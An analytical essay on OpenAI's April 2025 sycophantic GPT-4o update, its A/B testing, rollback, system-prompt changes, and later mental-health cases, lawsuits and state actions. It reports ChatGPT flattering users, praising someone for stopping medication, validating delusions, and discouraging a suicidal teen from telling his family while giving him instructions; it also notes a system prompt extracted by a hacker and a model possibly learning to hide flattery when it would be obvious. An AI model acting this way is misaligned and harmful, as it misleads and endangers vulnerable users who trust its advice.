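The case for a veto depends partly on the testers' record. OpenAI had some reason to discount their unease if they had complained about most earlier updates and those had turned out well, but very little if they rarely complained. The company has published nothing on this. Mowshowitz's minimum demand, that OpenAI look for the cause of the unease, is easier to defend, because doing so would at worst have delayed the release and the testers reportedly already had a good idea of the cause.

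A sycophancy evaluation might have helped most at this point, because the testers had only an impression to set against several favourable numbers. With a sycophancy score, they could have shown that the quality users liked was one the assistant was supposed to avoid under the Model Spec.

The A/B test was OpenAI's closest measure of customer demand before the launch, and it favoured the flattering version. In Hirschman's terms, customers who received a worse product became less likely to exit. Employees objected but lost the argument because customers seemed to disagree with them. This is a problem for the view that customers correct sycophancy, since OpenAI made its mistake by deferring to them. It only partly supports the view that staff judgement corrects it, because the staff who judged correctly could not stop the release.

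### Whether a longer trial would have gone differently

A defender of the market can reply that a short trial measures only first impressions. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement about the update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise for one business idea may seem deserved, but after the chatbot had called ten ideas brilliant, most people would suspect that it says this to everyone. Users might then have come to dislike HH, and a longer test would have shown lower ratings and fewer visits.

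Even a months-long A/B test might not have predicted the reaction. People in a small test use the model separately and usually can't compare its responses. After the full release, users could post their conversations and see that ChatGPT had called other people geniuses too, which may have been what put them off.

There is also some evidence that people keep using a flattering model for a long time. Staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. But those versions were less blatantly flattering than HH and had other attractions.

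Frequent use is not a reliable sign that a product is doing people good. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers published the results in March 2025, a month before the HH release. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. It also can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because people who are already lonely may turn to a chatbot more.

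To find out whether first impressions explain HH's win, OpenAI would need to randomly assign users to HH or GG, the version it later restored, and follow them for perhaps three months. It would compare how many returned each week, how many cancelled paid subscriptions, and whether their choices between the two models' answers changed as they got used to one model. It would also need to ask people, weeks after they took advice on a real decision, how it had turned out. If HH's lead in return visits shrank and then reversed, the reply would be right, and better-designed market tests could catch this kind of flattery. If the lead lasted while HH users' decisions turned out worse, running the test longer would have led OpenAI to the same mistake.

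ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, more than enough for a months-long test. By a standard rule of thumb, about 40,000 people in each group are enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference in a return rate near 50%. But such a test would be unethical, because no company should keep people on a model for months once it knows that the model endorses dangerous choices. OpenAI could still publish the daily results of its original A/B test, which would at least show whether HH's lead was growing or fading when the company decided to launch.

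## 24 April to 2 May 2025: the complaints and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The official release note, which BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduced, listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later admitted that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had put too little in the note.

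Complaints about flattery were already circulating. *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) describes them spreading over about ten days and rising steeply after Altman's announcement. Romero first saw them from an anonymous X account called Near. *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* (Al-Sibai) refers to "weeks of user complaints". So people had also objected to the version that HH replaced, but neither writer mentions a response from OpenAI before that weekend.

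HH drew complaints at once, and screenshots spread across X and Reddit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw it. That day, about 48 hours after announcing the update, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although parts of it were very good. He promised some fixes that day and others during the week.

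Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The ChatGPT teams met that day in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday 29 April Altman wrote that it was complete for free users and would "hopefully" reach paying users later that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*).

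OpenAI published its first statement that night and a much longer account on Friday 2 May. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the first "relatively thin" but said the second reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) identifies it as a model dated 20 November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was GG, from late March. Their account is more likely to be right, since they interviewed OpenAI employees and the company wrote that it was returning to "the previous GPT-4o version".

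### The change to the system prompt

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator had tricked ChatGPT into revealing the versions from before and after Sunday night's change. Willison compared the two.

The old prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" during a conversation and to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". It also told it to make the conversation feel natural and to show "genuine curiosity". OpenAI replaced this passage with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user", be direct, "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and "maintain professionalism and grounded honesty that best represents OpenAI and its values".

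On Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, posted that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". His post added to the suspicion that the old wording had caused the flattery. Willison at first blamed the line about matching the user's vibe. OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not the cause, and other observers said it had been there for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap until the old model returned.

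Outside critics could see that the model was sycophantic, but the only part of the system they could get access to was the system prompt, which was not the source of the problem. If OpenAI had changed only the prompt and the screenshots had become less embarrassing, many critics might have considered the problem solved.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saw a similar danger in training. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that a company trying to teach a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat (2025), she considered system prompts too blunt for getting a model to disagree gracefully, and said OpenAI was relying more on training.

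### What people posted

Many of the best-known exchanges were jokes or tests. The user who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea was mocking ChatGPT, which replied that the idea "has potential". Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and CNN reported that ChatGPT said this was not "wrong". Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them. The Reddit user who proposed selling a product on a stick published both the prompt and the reply, and said ChatGPT had urged them to invest $30,000.

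The most alarming example was also a test, in which AISafetyMemes, a commentary account on X, wrote to ChatGPT as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that the family had made radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) called the message an example prompt. By July, Georgetown Law had listed the exchange as a reported case without mentioning that the user was pretending.

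Del Valle reports in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply. The screenshot could still be genuine, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, stored memories and custom instructions can change them, and OpenAI may have altered the system prompt in between. But nobody can tell from the screenshot how often HH replied that way.

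Some users may have been sincere. One told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Another wrote that they had stopped their meds and gone through a spiritual awakening, and it answered, "I am so proud of you." It is unclear from the news reports whether either user was sincere. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it said there was no evidence that any human is literally a god. That answer is better, but the comparison is imperfect because Stewart asked a question, while the earlier user made a claim.

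The staged exchanges are still useful evidence because anyone can judge the advice in them. Someone who asks about a soggy cereal café already knows the right answer, whereas advice is normally close to a credence good, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after they receive it. The exchanges can't show how many sincere users HH misled.

A Reddit post quoted in VentureBeat comes closer to that question. The writer's friend was asking ChatGPT about relationship troubles. The writer thought ChatGPT had been good at this before, but now it confirmed every negative thought and told the friend to break up. The story is second-hand and nobody has checked it. If it is true, a bystander noticed the sycophancy, while the friend apparently took the replies for advice.

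### Why the defect was easy to see

GPT-4o's manner changed almost overnight, so regular users could compare it with the ChatGPT they had used the day before. If OpenAI had added the same flattery in small steps over a year, each version would have seemed much like the last. The change also reached everyone who used the default model, so anyone who suspected a problem could ask a friend or search Reddit and find others with the same complaint.

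A single screenshot was enough to show the problem. Anyone could see that it was absurd to call a novelty-poo business "genius", without any expertise or knowledge of the user's life. It would be harder to show that ChatGPT had given a woman poor advice about her café, because a critic would need her accounts, some idea of what a good adviser would have asked, and a reader willing to go through it all.

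The flattery also insulted users who thought they could see through it. Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an "AI philosopher", asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT put it at 130–145. ChatGPT told another user, who had complained about the sycophancy, that noticing it showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most". Romero thought such praise was hard to bear because it implies that the flatterer doubts we can handle the truth. Experienced users had both a reason to complain and a large audience.

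### Why vocal users hated what the A/B testers had liked

HH had won its A/B test shortly before. The journalist Kelsey Piper compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then angered Coca-Cola drinkers. She guessed that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Goldman's experience fits this guess. She enjoyed it when ChatGPT called her outline ideas "amazing" and "a game-changer", until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

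The complaints began immediately, which fits poorly with Piper's explanation that users like flattery in small doses but tire of it with more exposure. The users in the A/B tests had also had more than a brief exposure to the new model, and they reportedly came back to use it more. Perhaps people who use ChatGPT for hours a day tired of the praise sooner.

Romero suggested instead that the critics were an influential minority. He supposed that most users accept flattery as long as it isn't too obvious, while a smaller group wants an AI to challenge them. This is numerically possible. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users disliked HH enough to complain, that would be 500,000 people, easily enough to fill X and Reddit with complaints for a weekend. At the same rate, an A/B group of 100,000 would include 100 such people, who would barely change the group's average.

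Jang said some users appreciated HH's outgoing, emoji-rich personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, and Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* noted with concern that "lots of users seemed to like" it. But the dislike extended beyond engineers. One X user reported that their "non technical" sister had written to say that ChatGPT was constantly validating her and that she found it hard to trust.

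People may also have learned from each other what to look for. Romero, who writes about AI for a living, says he noticed the sycophancy only after other users had pointed it out. This could explain why a few early warnings became a general outcry in two days, though not why the first users complained.

It seems most likely that a discontented minority posted about the flattery and taught others to notice it, and that weariness played some part among heavy users. OpenAI could test this with its records from the weekend. If repeated exposure was the cause, each user's rate of thumbs-down clicks should have risen with the number of replies they had received. If the critics were an unusual minority, the rate should have stayed low for nearly everyone else. If users learned from posts, the rate should have jumped for both new and heavy users as the screenshots spread. OpenAI has not published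 any of this data.

If the minority explanation is right, OpenAI withdrew a model that most of its customers liked or tolerated. The objectors may have been few, but they succeeded because they were prominent and plainly had a point.

### Error or method

Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI had made a mistake or had just gone too far in a direction it would keep taking. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023 while its board was trying to replace Altman, took the second view. He wrote that companies tune models to please people at all costs, without letting them work out how to be both honest and polite. He called flattery "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and said Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement", a deeper fault that a patch would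 not fix, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025).

Lambert blamed an error in training and measurement. He was surprised by how many respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the reaction. He also said HH might have been a far better assistant for most tasks, failing only at personal reflection and debate.

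Shear's word "inevitable" is too strong, because optimisation reduced sycophancy on most prompts in tests by Shapira and colleagues. His diagnosis was still close to the one OpenAI published days later. Lambert may well be right that nobody intended the result, but a company that keeps training on approval and choosing models by their popularity could make the same error again, perhaps in a form that is harder to notice.

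Several critics expected that. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He thought AI could not yet flatter people skilfully but eventually would. Romero suspected that Altman regretted how blatant the flattery was, rather than the flattery itself. His evidence was thin, mainly Altman's remark that the affair had "been interesting".

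The argument holds whatever Altman's motives were. María Victoria Carro, who studies AI at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust if it is "too obvious". If less obvious sycophancy doesn't reduce trust, a company has a commercial reason to remove the obvious kind but little reason to look for the rest. Willison was worried about the sycophancy that users do trust, and told Goldman that people might make important decisions using advice that was "really just meant to make them feel good about themselves".

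### How the correction worked

Within a weekend, users had noticed the defect, and enough of them complained prominently that OpenAI could not overlook it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the affair "an embarrassing reputational stumble", and Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. The critics included Shear and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. Their opinions matter to the people OpenAI hires and does business with.

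There is no comparable evidence that customers left. None of these accounts gives a figure for cancelled subscriptions or lost users, and most monthly subscriptions would not have come up for renewal within four days. OpenAI may have feared that people would leave, but it finished the rollback for free users before paying ones. Unless the reason was technical, that is an odd order for a company worried mainly about cancellations.

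User complaints, which Hirschman called "voice", brought about the rollback, and complaining took unusually little effort. A ChatGPT user could post a screenshot in seconds, amuse thousands of strangers and get a reply from the company's chief executive.

OpenAI could also respond easily. It decided to withdraw HH on Sunday, and its teams searched for the cause on Monday. It could withdraw the model before understanding the fault because it still had the earlier version. Rewriting the system prompt took hours, and restoring the old model took about a day. The episode shows that OpenAI would act on complaints when doing so took little time or effort. It is weak evidence about what the company would do if a repair meant months of retraining or a drop in daily users. Where sycophancy has built up over many updates, there may be no recent version without it, and GG had faults of its own.

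Still, mockery of examples such as the soggy cereal did more than get an irritating tone removed. Within a week it also led OpenAI to acknowledge dangers that users are much less likely to notice for themselves, which is the strongest point in favour of public criticism. On Sunday Altman called the personality annoying but, as Del Valle noted, did not otherwise address the possible harm to users. On Tuesday OpenAI wrote that sycophantic interactions could "cause distress". On Friday it mentioned mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and conceded that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people increasingly used ChatGPT for it.

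### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first statement contained mostly general commitments. The company said it would:

- give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when collecting and using feedback;
- refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and build more guardrails for honesty;
- let more users test models and comment on them before release;
- offer several default personalities and let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour as they talk to it;
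- explore "democratic" ways for users to influence the defaults.

The account of 2 May was more specific about releases. OpenAI undertook to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
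- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- make people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice a larger part of its safety work.

OpenAI's promise about blocking launches addresses the decision that went wrong in April. It is close to the veto Mowshowitz wanted testers to have, but OpenAI's managers would still decide when a tester's unease was serious enough to block a launch. The company set no threshold, deadline or outside check.

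Some of the other measures address overt sycophancy better than subtle sycophancy. Volunteer alpha testers are likely to resemble the enthusiasts who objected to HH, so they would probably notice gushing praise but might miss one-sided advice. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click made seconds after an answer, but it would reflect the café owner's loss only if she came to blame ChatGPT for it. A choice of personalities lets people avoid flattery if they dislike it, but those who enjoy it may be able to keep it. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on users' clicks.

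Outsiders had little way to check any of this. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent verification, so the behaviour of later models is the better guide to whether it kept its promises. The *Tech Brief* also asked how OpenAI had told the people who received HH's replies that it now considered such replies a safety concern. Restoring the old model did not address the advice those people had already taken.

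## From May 2025: what the restored version still did and how harm came to light

The rollback returned ChatGPT's users to GG, the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates referred to GG as well as HH. OpenAI restored GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing its gains in maths, science and coding.

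That motive is another reason to doubt the rival account in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which says that OpenAI restored a model from November 2024. A company trying to keep its latest technical gains would be unlikely to have gone back five months.

A market corrects a defect only if the replacement lacks it, and the restored version of GPT-4o still flattered users. The rollback returned the flattery to roughly its level of a month earlier, which had drawn complaints but no general outcry. The withdrawn update may have made the restored version look better, since users probably found it restrained after four days of stronger flattery.

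On 8 May, nine days after the rollback, Adler asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed". He had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, and his team had checked whether a model could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. He feared that preventing AI misbehaviour might be much harder than the world could yet manage. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, also doubted that a quick fix would be enough and thought companies would have to change how they develop and train their models.

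### People who trusted what ChatGPT told them

OpenAI had received the first warning before it released HH. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people describing wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. The senders wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few colleagues and asked them to look into the matter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

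More such conversations came to light over the following months. ChatGPT assured a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet, and urged him to warn national security agencies. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulation. In what seems to be the same man's case, Georgetown Law reports that the chatbot told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine, and said he could fly from a 19-storey building if he believed hard enough. Another user, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot, became increasingly erratic, and died after charging at police officers with a knife.

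By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

These replies count as subtle sycophancy because the people who received them took them for honest help, even though most outsiders would find them as absurd as anything HH wrote about soggy cereal. Someone who has spent weeks building a theory with a chatbot, or who is becoming manic, may find extravagant praise reasonable.

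The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It occasionally suggested that he call a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his plans. In its final messages, it gave him practical instructions. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing HH.

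### Which version people were using

The dates rule out HH, the version that became notorious, as the cause in Raine and make it an unlikely cause in most of the other cases. From late March until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, GG was the standard model for all but about five days.

| Default version | Approximate dates | Evidence from that period |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-4o | Until late March 2025 | The study of 981 users; probably most of the March emails; the start of Raine's conversations about suicide |
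| GG | Late March to 24 April | Raine's last weeks |
| HH | 24 to 29 April | The screenshots on X and Reddit |
| GG, restored | 29 April to August | Probably most of the crises reported from spring and summer |
| GPT-5 | From August | OpenAI's estimates of psychosis, mania and attachment |

The table does not show which version was in use during each crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not date all of the nearly 50 cases, and a weeks-long conversation could have begun under one version and ended under another. The March emails are also hard to match to a version, because GG came out only at the end of that month. Still, if the emails and Raine's early conversations came before GG, the trouble began before either of the updates that Altman called sycophantic.

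### How much of the harm ChatGPT caused

A transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but we can't learn much from it about what would have happened without the chatbot. Some of these people were already ill, and others might have become ill anyway. Epidemiologists find that roughly 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, even if ChatGPT were harmless, the 500 million people who were using it each week in spring 2025 would have about 100,000 first episodes a year, and journalists could find 50 people who fell ill while using it.

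The cases are worrying because of the content of the conversations. A friend who told a frightened man to stop his medication would bear some blame for what followed, even if nobody could prove that the man would otherwise have stayed well. But the Times counted only the cases it found, so its count can't be used to determine how common such crises were or whether ChatGPT made them more common.

OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covered far more people. The researchers followed 981 people for a month and analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI began planning the study after launching a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024. Some outside testers who tried the voice early had said "I'll miss you" to it when their testing ended.

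The voice made no difference to people's wellbeing. The heaviest users, who fared worst on average, also had more emotional conversations, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious. The study could not show that heavy use caused the harm, and it did not isolate the effect of sycophancy. But it does show that OpenAI had reason to worry about its heaviest users before it released HH.

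After GPT-5's release, an OpenAI team under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, analysed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so those shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures describe how people wrote to ChatGPT, so they include people who would have been just as unwell without it. They also date from when a less validating model was the default, so they are weak evidence about GG. To learn whether GG made things worse, OpenAI would have to apply the same method to conversations from before March, from GG's two periods and from HH's few days, and compare the rates.

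Altman said that serious problems could arise for a tiny share of users who were "in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Most of these people presumably use ChatGPT without incident, so the range is not an estimate of how many people it harms. But it does mean that the people at risk are not a tiny, easily identified group.

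Harm this rare is also very hard to find by ordinary product testing. Suppose HH had raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%. Among 500 million users, that would be 50,000 more people each week. In an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group, about 80 people in the HH group would show these signs, compared with 70 in the other group, a gap that chance often produces. OpenAI would have needed roughly 1.2 million people in each group to detect the increase reliably. It would also have had to search conversations for signs of distress, which it was not doing at the time.

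Researchers have demonstrated cause and effect only for milder harms, such as the self-righteousness that Cheng and colleagues produced in experiments. A similar process, repeated for many hours a day, might well strengthen a delusion, but no one could ethically test this on people at risk.

Sycophancy also explains some cases better than others. Telling a man that his worthless formula is a historic discovery is flattery. Adam Raine's conversations are harder to classify. A model that goes along with a suicidal boy's wish to keep his family from finding out is putting what he wants ahead of what is good for him, which is sycophancy in the broad sense. Giving him instructions was a failure of the safeguards, which should have made the model refuse regardless of what he wanted. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A less sycophantic model with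 the same weak safeguards might have done him the same harm.

### The private lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death on 26 August 2025. After they sued, OpenAI made its admission about long conversations and promised to make ChatGPT "more supportive in moments of crisis".

Seven more suits followed on 6 November, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese log of corporate misconduct that cites the Associated Press. Two legal organisations filed them in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

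That allegation resembles what employees told the Times about HH, but it concerns OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The staff who objected in April 2025 were discussing a single update to that model. Evidence that managers overruled testers about HH would not show that anyone had warned them a year earlier.

By October 2026, there were dozens of private suits against OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In another, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in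 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

California's courts have grouped many of these cases in a single coordinated proceeding, and Tech Justice Law expects the newest ones to join it. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) described the Raine case as the one that would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Jurors would have to decide whether ChatGPT's responses contributed to a death, which the transcripts don't settle.

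### The state attorneys general

In a letter dated 9 December 2025 and made public the next day, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general told AI companies to reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. The letter went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

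The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut involving a man and his 83-year-old mother. It does not identify the chatbot involved in each case, so the list is evidence about the industry, not GPT-4o alone. The coalition asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to changes such as robust safety testing, clear warnings and procedures for recalling a faulty product. OpenAI had in effect recalled HH within days, but the company itself decided to do so and chose the replacement.

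*40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a summary of the letter by the law firm Fox Rothschild, sets out the attorneys general's legal theory. The attorneys general defined sycophantic outputs as the product of a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, much as AI researchers had in 2021. They called such outputs "dark patterns", the usual name for designs that manipulate users, as Goedecke had in his blog post during the April backlash. They warned that companies could be liable under existing state laws that require them to warn customers of risks and not to market defective products.

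In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The same month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. The subpoena demanded records on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). Bernama (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds "model sycophancy" to the list. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

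OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation of $852 billion. Legal action can therefore put commercial pressure on the company before any court rules, because investors have to consider the risk of damages and forced product changes.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. On 14 October, eight US states sued separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The group was much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, but the states had reason to think such suits could succeed. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

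The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Misleading customers may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because it depends more on what OpenAI said and knew than on why a particular person died.

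The charge that OpenAI meant to build dependency looks harder to prove. OpenAI says that in April 2025 it rewarded approval and failed to notice the result, which would be careless but not deliberate. The states' best reply would be that the company knew more by May. Altman had publicly called GG's behaviour sycophantic, and OpenAI kept GG as the default for another three months.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In response, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages. Those measures could help teenagers, but they would do little for an adult who believes he has made a great discovery.

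### What internal documents could add

In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed questions that only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could answer: what the company knew about sycophancy before 25 April, who approved the update, how the update scored on the company's safety measures, and what tests OpenAI ran after the rollback to check that the correction had worked. The last question is the most relevant to GG. If OpenAI measured GG's sycophancy in May and found it acceptable, the records would show how much sycophancy it was prepared to tolerate. If OpenAI never measured it, the company closed the matter without knowing whether the defect was gone.

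The subpoena covers much of this, since its requests include both sycophancy and retention. Lawsuits have already made other OpenAI records public. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) describes documents unsealed in September 2026 in which employees of OpenAI and Microsoft warned privately that AI products could replace journalism. The documents concern news publishers and not the April update, but they show that litigation can reveal what employees told one another. The fullest accounts of HH and GG are still OpenAI's own post-mortem and the interviews its employees gave to the Times.

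### Why these harms took longer to surface

Altman publicly admitted the problem about two days after complaints about HH began. Raine's parents sued four and a half months after their son's death. The Times published its count of crises about seven months after the rollback, and the attorneys general sent their letter shortly afterwards. New York issued its subpoena after 13 months, and the eight states sued after 17.

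Part of this gap reflects how slowly lawsuits and officials move, rather than how visible the harm was. A bereaved family has to find the conversations, understand them and hire a lawyer, which takes far longer than posting a screenshot, and officials are slow with every kind of product. The first press reports of delusional conversations are a fairer comparison. Kashmir Hill had described several in the Times by July 2025, when Georgetown Law drew on her article. That was at most three months after the rollback, but still far longer than two days.

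The remaining difference comes largely from who reported the problem. HH's flattery annoyed the people who received it, and they complained. The people in the later cases were often delighted with ChatGPT, at least at first, and some used it for many hours a day. Those who wrote to Altman in March used what Hirschman called voice, but to express gratitude. On a dashboard they would have looked like ideal customers, because they gave good ratings and came back often. Relatives, reporters and lawyers had to object on their behalf, and could do so only after something had gone visibly wrong.

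OpenAI had seen something similar in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when its researchers looked into Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions that was built on OpenAI's technology. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Their protests at losing access were a sign of how dependent they had become. Some OpenAI employees thought it too risky to supply Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI at the time, later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

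In 2025, OpenAI's investigations team monitored ChatGPT for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search for self-harm or psychological distress. The company could therefore judge how many people were affected only from the emails and whatever appeared in public.

Even so, OpenAI began to act before anyone sued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it recognised the problem from the study with MIT, the HH affair, users' emails and accounts of troubling conversations online. In June, Heidecke gave a talk inside the company about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and colleagues told him afterwards about their own relatives and friends. GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions, came out in early August, weeks before the Raine suit. The public mockery of HH seems to have helped OpenAI recognise a more serious fault that most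 of the mockers had never encountered. Press reports and staff concern also contributed, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most.

All of these routes depended on harm that someone else could see, such as a death, a hospital stay or a man telling his family that he lived in a simulation. If GG told a woman that her café was a sound idea and she lost her savings, her relatives would probably blame the rent or the location. Neither she nor they would have a reason to bring up her conversations with GG.

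## August 2025 to spring 2026: users ask for GPT-4o back

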